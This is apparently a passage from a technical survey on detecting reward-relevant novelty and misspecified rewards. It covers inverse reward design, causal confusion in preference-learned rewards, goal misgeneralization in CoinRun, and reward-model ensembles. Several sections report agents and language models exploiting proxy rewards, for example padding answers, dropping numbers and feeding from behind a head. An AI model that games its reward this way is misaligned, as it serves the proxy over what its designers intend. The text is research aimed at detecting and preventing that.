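Worst-case planning needs a sensible reference point. If engineers measured every reward relative to the short path, that path would score 0 for all three lava weights, and the long path would score 15, −5 or −13. Its worst case would be −13, so the robot would take the short path through the lava. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average feature counts from training worked best. Training included no lava, so crossing lava then counts as the uncertain choice.

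Now suppose that the robot's features come from a classifier whose only classes are dirt, grass and target, and it labels lava as "target". The short path is then classified as three cells of dirt and two targets, so it is worth 17 points under all three lava weights. Its worst case is therefore also 17, and the cautious planner chooses it by a wide margin. The robot may still be slightly unsure what a target is worth, but it has no separate uncertainty about lava. This is an extreme case of feature collapse. The features aren't sufficient for a set of rewards in which lava and targets have different values, so no amount of caution in planning can recover the lost uncertainty about lava.

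### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they call Lavaland. The training world was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test worlds were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. The first version had a lava indicator that had always been zero in training. The second had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training, but at test one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. In both versions, inverse reward design led to fewer errors than following the designed reward literally. In the second, the robot headed for targets that both sensors identified as targets.

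Two harder versions removed the indicators. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a bell curve specific to its terrain. The designers wanted to give 1 point for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, they fitted a linear reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognize the three familiar terrains and assigned the points to its outputs.

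When the reward was defined on raw observations, the results were essentially the same as in the simple versions, and the robot avoided lava although nobody had built a feature for it. A likely reason is that a linear reward on 50 numbers has many more weights than three terrains can determine. Lava differs from familiar terrain partly in directions that made little difference in training, so plausible rewards assign it different values.

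Every method did much worse when the reward was defined on classifier outputs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the classifier labels each cell before the reward applies, so it is fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target, which attracts a robot that follows the designed reward literally. Inverse reward design also had to find a linear reward that reproduced behaviour based on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the observations. This made its task harder, as did having to estimate its uncertainty about that reward. This robot still reasoned about the raw observations, so it was better off than the one in the example above, which had only the labels.

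The researchers also concede that a linear reward fails on a poor encoding, such as terrain encoded as red, green and blue colour values. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. A linear reward has to value the target at the sum of lava and grass. If lava has a reward of −20 and grass −0.2, the target gets −20.2, and no choice of weights makes lava bad and the target good while grass stays near zero. Other limitations are that the inference has to solve a planning problem many times and that the model of the designer assumes simple, independent errors.

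The robot avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones, which is the most serious limitation the paper concedes. The experiment could not show how much this matters because lava was the only new terrain, so a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar cell would have had a perfect score. In the office, the same caution could keep the cleaning robot out of every room with green walls.

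### The prior decides between vases and paint

One can turn inverse reward design into a novelty detector by scoring an input x by how much its reward varies across the plausible weights:

Var(w·φ(x)) = φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x)

V is the covariance matrix of the weights under the posterior. If the weights are independent, each feature adds its squared value times the variance of its weight to the score. Suppose a vase and a green wall each have a feature equal to 1, neither appeared in training, and the prior gives both weights a standard deviation of 10. Each then adds 100, so the detector scores them equally. If the prior for wall colour instead has a standard deviation of 0.1, the green wall adds 0.01 and the vase still adds 100. Measuring the disagreement of learned reward models extends this idea to neural networks.

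The designers want this behaviour, but it comes entirely from the prior, not from the designed reward or the training offices. Someone has to tell the robot that objects on the floor often matter and colours rarely do, using a representation with separate features for each. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), whose method trains agents against the worst reward that still correlates with the designed one, describes finding meaningful reward features as an unsolved problem.

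### Asking which reward is better

A robot that represents its uncertainty about the reward can also query the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to the problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose them. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, a 7-dollar nonstop, without noticing that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The program then gives her a choice between two rewards. One would lead it to buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. She prefers the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her.

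Each question is chosen because its answer should reveal the most about the intended reward. Comparing mediocre options provides information that the designer's final choice can't, because that choice shows only what she thinks is best. In tests with simulated answers, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

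This worked because the training data contained overnight flights, although the reward did not include them. It would not work for lava if training contained none. Alice judges each reward by the behaviour it produces in training, so her answers would be the same whatever she thought of lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training.

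*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore has the robot keep asking questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches and asks which of several rewards would work best in each one. Until it has learned enough, it prefers paths whose reward is fairly certain. In one experiment, some features stayed at zero in the early batches and became active in later ones. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach nearly optimal behaviour, compared with at most 30 when all the features were active from the start.

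That is a modest sacrifice for handling features nobody had taught the robot about. But the robot's list already included the new features, so the experiment tested how fast a robot learns a weight, not whether it notices something its features leave out. The answers also came from a program that knew the intended reward. Caution was a drawback here too, because before the careful robot had learned the reward, it often stayed near its starting point and gave up reasonably safe rewards. Liampas calls this blindness to success.

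### Teaching a robot a missing feature

If the robot has no feature for vases, a person has to provide one. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach a robot arm new features by hand. To teach it to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person holds the arm above the laptop and then moves it away. The person usually doesn't have to assign numbers to positions. By default, the method assumes that the feature is highest at the start of each movement and decreases along the way, so a movement recorded as ten positions gives 45 comparisons between pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds it to its reward.

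The robot also has a way to discover that it needs a lesson. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence in those features is

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²)

where a_H is the actual push and a_H* is the smallest sufficient one. Suppose the only known feature is height above the table. A downward push of strength 5, where 4.9 would have been enough, gives a difference of about 1. A sideways push of strength 5 leaves the height unchanged, so no push at all would have been enough, and the difference is 25. The confidence is about 25 times lower, and if it falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a new feature.

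This can reveal missing features, but only if a person has already noticed the problem. Someone would have to push the cleaning robot away from the vase in time. The robot also needs observations detailed enough to learn from. In the tests, its raw state included the positions of the objects, so it could learn a feature that depended on the laptop. With ten lessons from an expert, the robot learned most of the six test features well. It learned the hardest one, a penalty for passing between two objects, only roughly, even though the expert gave explicit values for some of those movements. When novices taught the features in a simulator, the benefit for the final reward was less clear.

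Teaching features one at a time may not be the best use of people's effort. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that its method, which learns a reward from all three kinds of feedback, did better than teaching features one at a time whenever a feature was missing. The feedback in this study also came from simulated people.

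Pushing the arm is also ambiguous, because moving it away from a laptop may move it away from a nearby cup too. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that people move the object instead and leave the robot's path unchanged, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a neighbouring cup that it need not. Every model trained on movements of the arm learned to avoid the area around both objects. When trained on movements of the laptop, their best model learned a feature close to the correct one, while Bobu and colleagues' method couldn't connect the feature to the laptop. The researchers produced the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would give them. Their models also describe each object by a type from a fixed list. The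 list includes vases, but an object whose type is missing would cause the original problem again.

### Asking about a feature by name

The newest methods start from a list of candidate features and work out which ones people have failed to explain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a person's demonstration τ as

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

where θ_i is the intended weight of feature i and β_i is the attention that the person paid to it. If β_i is zero, θ_i has no effect on the probability, and the demonstrations reveal nothing about it. Lava's weight dropped out because its feature count was zero, and here inattention has the same effect.

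The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people who care about a feature, such as a distance, and pay attention to it tend to keep it steady. GPT-5.2, a language model, first removes features that a typical person would consider unimportant for the task. The robot then names a feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking without naming it lowered it by 0.018. Part of this advantage came from how the method weighted the new demonstrations. When all conditions used the same weighting, the differences were not statistically significant.

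A follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. It builds the kind of prior needed in the vase and paint examples, which keeps what the robot has learned about well-taught features, is flat for poorly taught ones, and holds weights near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. Questions chosen to reduce the robot's uncertainty then concentrate on the poorly taught features. After five questions in simulation, the learned reward was on average 13% better than with the standard method, and up to 30.8% better in one setting. Another 12-person study also found an improvement, although the researchers told the system which features people had taught poorly. If the language model wrongly labeled vases irrelevant, the robot would start out confident that they don't matter and would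 be unlikely to ask about them.

The variance test can fail for the cleaning robot if no training office contains a vase. The number of vases is then zero in every demonstration, so the test would probably classify this count as a feature that people had controlled perfectly, and the robot would not ask about it. A novelty detector could help by monitoring the listed features and prompting a question whenever one takes a value it never had in training. The robot would then ask about the first vase it saw, and it could ignore the green walls if the language model had already removed wall colour from the list.

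Someone or something would still have to write the list. A language model told that the robot will clean offices would very likely include vases, cables and wet floors. It might omit chalk marks drawn on the floor to show where the new desks should go, which the robot would count as dirt.

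## Causes of the reward and things that merely accompany it

Training data can also mislead a robot about the features they contain if two of those features always occur together. Suppose the cleaning robot trains during a rainy season. On wet days, people carry mud into the office and leave their umbrellas by the door. The robot earns points for dirt, but a network could predict those points almost as well by counting umbrellas.

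A small diagram shows what affects what:

rain → mud on shoes → dirt on the floor → designed reward

rain → umbrellas by the door

An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would directly change the second. A causal parent of the reward has an arrow leading directly to it, as dirt does. The robot's actions are also a parent, but the diagram leaves them out. An ancestor has a chain of one or more arrows leading to the reward, so dirt, mud and rain are all ancestors. Umbrellas are a spurious correlate of the reward. They appear together with it in the data, but no chain of arrows leads from them to the reward, so bringing more umbrellas into the room would not change it.

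### Four kinds of change

| What happens | Example | Should the detector raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A cause takes new values | Two kilograms of soil lie on the floor | Usually |
| A correlate changes alone | The company hands out orange umbrellas | Only if the policy or a learned reward relies on umbrellas |
| The link between them breaks | A new cloakroom opens, so muddy rooms no longer contain umbrellas | Only if the policy or a learned reward relies on umbrellas |
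| The rule giving reward changes | The tenants start saving spilled coffee grounds for compost | Yes, but the rooms look the same as before |

Asking whether a semantic shift has occurred would not help here, because none of the four examples involves a new class of object.

The cloakroom is harmless to a robot that looks at the floor, but a robot that chooses rooms by their umbrellas will now skip the muddy ones, so the cloakroom is a reward-relevant shift for that robot. A learned reward that relies on umbrellas is a problem even if the current policy still works, because further training would teach the robot to seek out umbrellas.

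Broken links are also hard to see one feature at a time. Suppose dirt and umbrellas, each measured in standard deviations from its average, have a correlation of 0.95 in training. For two such features a and b with correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A room at 1.5 for both dirt and umbrellas has D² = 2.3, which is ordinary. A room at 1.5 for dirt and −1.5 for umbrellas has D² = 90, although neither value is unusual alone. If the representation drops umbrellas, both rooms score 2.25 and the detector flags neither. That is correct for a robot that looks at the floor, but if the robot follows umbrellas, the detector has missed a relevant change in the second room.

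When the rule changes, no detector that sees only the rooms can react, so someone has to tell the robot.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

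The designed reward was correct in this case, but it had always come with reaching the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach the end instead. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often an agent picks up the coin in passing.

A little variety in where the coin appears during training helps agents learn to collect it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

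Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts of their agents, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, had learned different correlates of the same reward. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest next to the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the actor kept moving right, through the wall and away from the place the critic rated highest.

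This complicates the choice of features for a detector. Features taken from the agent's own networks should respond when a correlate it relies on changes, and that is a real advantage. They may not respond when a cause it has learned to ignore moves elsewhere, as the coin did. A detector that used only the critic's output would very likely have missed it. (The critic's hidden features may still have contained the coin, since maps of the pixels that influenced its estimate highlighted both the coin and the wall.)

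Relying on an ancestor of the reward can also go wrong. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys cause reward only while there are chests left to open.

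### Reward models that learned the wrong thing

A reward model can make the same mistake before any agent has trained on it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. The most systematic study is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Tien, He and colleagues used simulated robots whose true rewards were known. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements and used the true reward to determine which movement was better. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained an agent on the reward model.

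| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad behaviour than for the behaviour of agents trained on the true reward, so poor training of the agents does not explain the failures.

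In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Its speed has no positive effect on the true reward, but speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. The agent then spun the arm far faster than in any of the comparisons, so a tiny error in the reward model produced a large learned reward. Removing the joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs drastically improved the result.

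The feeding task failed for a different reason. The distance between spoon and mouth is a cause of the reward, but in the training data the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding them. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the misused input was relevant. Knowing which features cause the reward is not enough if the training data cover only part of their range.

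In these failures, optimizing a wrong reward often takes the agent into unfamiliar situations, which a detector could look for. Tien and colleagues estimated how different the agent's observations and actions were from those used to train the reward model. In the feeding task, this measure was 4.7 when the reward model's inputs included the food and 45.7 when they did not. But when they subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity from the learned reward, performance got worse. The agent appears to have exploited errors in the network that estimated familiarity, which the researchers had trained beforehand and did not update. Miao and colleagues had more success with a similar penalty on language models, so the choice of space for measuring distance probably matters here too.

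### Testing for invariance

If the umbrellas accompany dirt only because of the local weather and habits, the relation between umbrellas and reward should differ from office to office, while the relation between dirt and reward stays the same. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests for this stability by fitting a model of the reward to each possible set of features and checking whether the model holds equally well in every environment. It keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes this check.

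Suppose rooms in office A contain an average of 20 grams of dirt and two umbrellas. In office B, where more people walk to work, the averages are 30 grams and six umbrellas.

| Features in the model | Office A | Office B | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points on average | 30 points on average | No |
| Umbrellas | 10 points per umbrella | 5 points per umbrella | No |
| Dirt | 1 point per gram | 1 point per gram | Yes |
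| Dirt and umbrellas | 1 point per gram, 0 per umbrella | 1 point per gram, 0 per umbrella | Yes |

Dirt is the only feature that appears in both passing sets, so ICP returns dirt. Apart from statistical error, the true set of parents always passes, so a feature common to all passing sets must be a parent. This holds only if the robot observes all the parents and the rule that determines reward is the same in every office.

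*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to agents. It assumes that each observation could have come from only one underlying state, and that variables at one time step affect only that step's reward and the variables at the next step. Each environment alters a single variable, which must not be an ancestor of the reward.

The last condition can prevent ICP from finding any causes. If two offices are equally dirty and differ only in their umbrellas, and the robot behaves the same way in both, its reward has the same distribution in each. The empty set of variables then passes ICP's test, so ICP returns no variables. ICP needs offices that differ in dirt to identify dirt as a cause. Zhang and colleagues note that ICP can still find the right variables if ancestors change, but their guarantee that the resulting features behave alike in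 all environments no longer holds.

### Why parents are not enough

As the fruit game showed, an agent has to predict future rewards as well as the present one. In an example with two variables, x¹ and x² (the superscripts are labels, not powers), Zhang and colleagues let the reward depend only on x², while the next value of x² depends on x¹:

x¹ now → x² at the next step → reward at the next step

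Suppose the reward equals x², and x² at the next step equals x¹ now. One state has x¹ = 0 and x² = 0, and another has x¹ = 5 and x² = 0. Both give a reward of 0 now, but at the next step the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. A representation that keeps only the reward's parent, x², treats the two states as identical. Similarly, in CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, but predicting the total reward also requires their velocities.

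Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, keeping all the reward's ancestors is enough to make states with the same features equivalent under bisimulation. Their algorithm applies ICP to the reward, then to each parent it finds, until no new variables appear. It handles only linear relationships and may have to test every subset of variables, or about a million subsets for 20 variables.

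One method for camera images trained a neural network to predict the next image and the reward, while a second network tried to guess the environment from the first network's features. The first network also learned to make this guess difficult. After training with two background colours, it predicted the movements of a simulated running body in front of new colours better than a network trained on the same two colours without this additional goal. When trained with only one background colour, the method could not separate the background from the body.

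Training the cleaning robot in offices with several wall colours might help in the same way, but it wouldn't help with the vase, because no training office contained one. Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that if a variable has the same value in every training environment, the test gives the same result whether or not the features include it.

### Training reward models on causes

Developers of language models rarely have separate environments to compare, so recent methods create the missing variation or ask people for it. The underlying problem, described in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), is that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

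In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to create the variation. The language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers that are attached to an unrelated question and labelled "tie". Neither answer helps with that question, so length and style should not decide between them.

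With Gemma-2-9B-IT, this raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench to 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for an earlier method of adding data. On a benchmark that alters texts without changing their meaning, it did better for 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Those alterations closely resemble nuisance shifts, so the features of such a reward model may also suit a novelty detector. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, accuracy on difficult chat questions was 61.7%, lower than the earlier method's 64.8%.

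In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's features into two lists and predict the reward from only one. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the other list, and training the features makes that prediction as hard as possible. Together, the two lists must contain enough information to rebuild the original features.

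On unfamiliar mathematics problems, the new method chose the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. The researchers also planted a correlate by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, the phrase appeared equally often before preferred and rejected answers. As a result, accuracy on familiar kinds of questions fell by 11.4 percentage points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM, and 1.7 for the new method.

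InfoRM, whose features separated hacked answers well for Miao and colleagues, did badly in one of these experiments. After a language model trained on InfoRM's rewards, the share of familiar mathematics problems it solved fell from 66.9% to 48.0%, and the predicted reward diverged sharply from the true score. A useful next step would be to check whether InfoRM's outlier test flags that model's answers.

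Despite its name, this method cannot directly tell a cause from a correlate. If a phrase helps to predict preferences, the adversary pushes it out of the second list and the reward loss pulls it into the first. The first list's limited capacity may explain why it resisted the planted phrase. A detector could also watch the second list, which should keep much of what the reward ignores, but that list would include the paint as well as the vase.

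People can show which features cause the reward by giving reasons for their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the person's choices fit a preference for size and a preference for red equally well. If the person adds "because it is larger", the robot can learn that the preference is for size.

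Their method turns the reason into a direction ψ in feature space and splits a movement's features φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ_∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ_⊥ = φ − φ_∥

If φ = (3, 4) and the reason points along (1, 0), φ splits into (3, 0), which lies along the reason, and a remainder of (0, 4). Training makes the first part explain the person's choice. The stricter version also makes the remainder contribute equally to the rewards of both movements.

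In a test of this, simulated arms had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the cubes' colours were then swapped. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, a standard reward model chose correctly 54% of the time after the swap. Training on a second task in which the larger cube had the other colour raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 78%. A program generated the reasons, and real people's explanations may be less reliable.

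### Causes of the wrong reward

Causal methods find the causes of whatever reward the designers give them. Suppose the cleaning robot measures dirt with a scale under its dust bin:

dirt picked up → weight of the bin → designed reward

dirt picked up → cleaner floor → intended reward

Bin weight is a parent of the designed reward but only a correlate of the intended one. In training, heavier bins and cleaner floors always went together, but a robot that emptied a pot of decorative gravel into its bin would earn a large reward and leave the office worse than before. ICP applied to a thousand offices would return bin weight with high confidence, which is correct for the designed reward but wrong for the intended one. More data of the same kind would increase that confidence without correcting the error.

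Human preferences can also differ from the reward that developers intend. Yang and colleagues define causal factors as those sufficient to predict people's preferences. If people choose longer answers because they look thorough, length is a cause of their choices, even when it adds nothing to the quality the developers want. Srivastava and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that the true reward depends only on attributes their language model can identify. The information about the intended reward then comes from the language model's list, so the method misses any attribute that matters but isn't on the list.

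### Data that could separate the two rewards

To distinguish bin weight from a clean floor, the designers need cases where the bin is heavy but the floor is dirty, or the bin is light but the floor is clean. They also need a judgement of those cases that doesn't rely on the scale.

| | Clean floor | Dirty floor |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bin | Common in training | Informative |
| Light bin | Informative | Common in training |

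If a person prefers a clean floor and a light bin to a dirty floor and a heavy bin, their choice shows that the bin's weight is not what they care about. The designed reward cannot provide this judgement, because it is always higher for the heavier bin. Designers can create such cases deliberately by tipping gravel into the bin or cleaning a room before the robot arrives. The results from moving the coin in 2% of levels suggest that a few such cases may help a lot, although the game itself supplied the correct reward in those levels.

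A novelty detector can help find more broken links after deployment. A heavy bin above a dirty floor is an unusual combination of familiar values, so a detector that tracks how features vary together could flag it for a person to review. Disagreement between Lavaland's two sensors similarly marked the cells where the reward was uncertain. Broken links are therefore worth recording even when they do not affect the robot's current work. The robot does not have to stop for each one, since a person could review them together at the end of the day.

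Such feedback does not always repair a reward model. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added the agent's latest movements to the comparisons, used the true reward to judge them, and continued training. The agent still performed poorly.

The robot also needs to observe whatever the person is judging. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The arm brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so hiding it impaired reward learning rather than the ability to do the task. A cleaning robot that could read its scale but not see the floor could not learn what distinguishes the two heavy-bin cases, however many times a person explained which was better.

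## Disagreement among reward models as a measure of novelty

If heavy bins and clean floors always occur together in training, one reward model may learn to value heavy bins and another clean floors. Both fit the data, but they give different rewards to a heavy bin above a dirty floor. A novelty detector can use this disagreement as its signal, without measuring distance in any feature space.

Engineers train J reward models on the same task, usually with different random starting weights or different samples of the data, and give each new input x to all of them. If model j predicts the reward r_j(x) and the average prediction is r̄(x), the novelty score is the ensemble disagreement:

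D(x) = (1/J) Σ_j (r_j(x) − r̄(x))²

Suppose five simple models predict the cleaning robot's reward from the grams of dirt, the number of chairs and the presence of a vase. Dirt and chairs varied in training, so every model has learned to give one point per gram of dirt and nothing for chairs. No training room contained a vase, so each model's weight for vases is still its random starting value: 3, −1, 0, 2 or −4. All five models predict 20 points for a room with 20 grams of dirt and no vase, so D is 0. Adding ten chairs changes none of the predictions, so D stays at 0. Adding a vase changes the predictions to 23, 19, 20, 22 and 16, and D rises to 6.

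This is close to what a designer would want, since the score ignores the chairs and responds to a vase that isn't part of the designed reward. But the result depends on luck in two ways. If every training office had white walls, the models' weights for green paint are also leftover random values, and the paint raises D just as the vase does. And if training includes weight decay, all five vase weights shrink to almost zero, so the vase barely raises D.

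Distance in feature space reflects every change in the features, while disagreement reflects only changes that the models score differently. Ten extra chairs could move a room far from the training data without changing D. Two kilograms of dirt would also leave D at 0 if every model gave exactly one point per gram. In practice, the models' rates would differ slightly. Two models with rates of 0.99 and 1.01 would differ by 0.4 points at 20 grams and by 40 points at two kilograms, so disagreement can reveal extreme values of a feature even when the models have learned it well.

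### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models for language differ when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, with the seed setting each copy's starting weights and sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

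The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when used to choose answers. Given 16 candidates for a summary or an assistant's reply, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different candidates first more than half the time. Training a language model to maximize one model's reward made the reward models' rankings of its answers agree less, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. Disagreement therefore tends to rise as an optimized system moves away from the training data, as a novelty score should.

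D can be large even when reward models agree on how much better one answer is than another, because people's preferences determine only the difference between the two answers' rewards. If one model gives two answers 3 and 1 points and another gives them 13 and 11, both put the first answer 2 points ahead, yet D is 25 for each answer. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero.

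Averaging the models' scores also improved the answers. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several Reddit summaries, a still larger reward model scored the pick higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five models that shared the same pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewards

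Averaging across the ensemble did not remove every error. In the assistant's preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds, roughly half of the language model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

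The researchers also trained language models against each reward model in the ensemble separately. Summary length and missing numbers changed in the same direction for every reward model, while the share of outputs that were lists reached about half for three of the five. These plots show features of the text, not the spread of the rewards, so they are indirect evidence about a disagreement detector. But Eisenstein and colleagues also show a long, unresponsive answer that received a positive reward from every reward model, and a detector based on disagreement would probably have missed it.

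They attribute the failure to how ensembles extrapolate. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but to underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extend the same trend. The random vase weights in the example above are therefore an optimistic assumption. Real reward models start from pretrained features and learn from the same comparisons, so their leftovers can point in the same direction.

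In an earlier experiment, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) directly compared disagreement among reward models with their error. Gleave and Irving gave each copy of one pretrained language model a different random final layer and a different sample of the preference data, then fine-tuned each copy in full. They first used disagreement to choose which comparisons between summaries to train on, picking the one the models disagreed on most from every 16 until they had 4,096. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons.

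This could have happened just because all the comparisons were about equally useful. To check, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the data and calculated each ensemble's error by treating that model's predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that fine-tuning from one pretrained model leaves the members too alike. A similar way of choosing comparisons had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games.

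### Shared error and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results with a short calculation. Suppose model j's reward for an answer is the true quality q plus an error with two independent parts:

r_j = q + c + u_j

All the models share the error c, and each model j also has its own error u_j. Both errors average zero over the possible answers, and every u_j has the same variance, Var(u).

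The error of the average reward is c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J, so

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

In the disagreement, q and c cancel, because they are in every model's reward and also in the average. This leaves r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū. The expected square of that difference is Var(u) − Var(u)/J, so

E[D] = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

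The shared error appears in the first formula and is absent from the second. With five models, this can make disagreement misleading:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1/5 = 1.02 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The models in the first ensemble disagree a tenth as much as those in the second, but their average reward has about five times the error variance. Adding models to the first ensemble would barely reduce that variance, which would still be 1.0001 with a thousand models.

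Optimization makes the difference more serious, because a search for high rewards also finds answers with large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average reward. They prove that if large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, this reward overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean error. With 32 answers, the limit is 2.7 for the first ensemble and 1.2 for the second.

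### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope to estimate c from the scores by some cleverer statistic than their spread. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any function h(x) that averages zero over the possible answers. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Here e_j is model j's total error. The quality and the shared error have changed, but every score is the same, so any detector that uses only the scores receives the same data in both cases.

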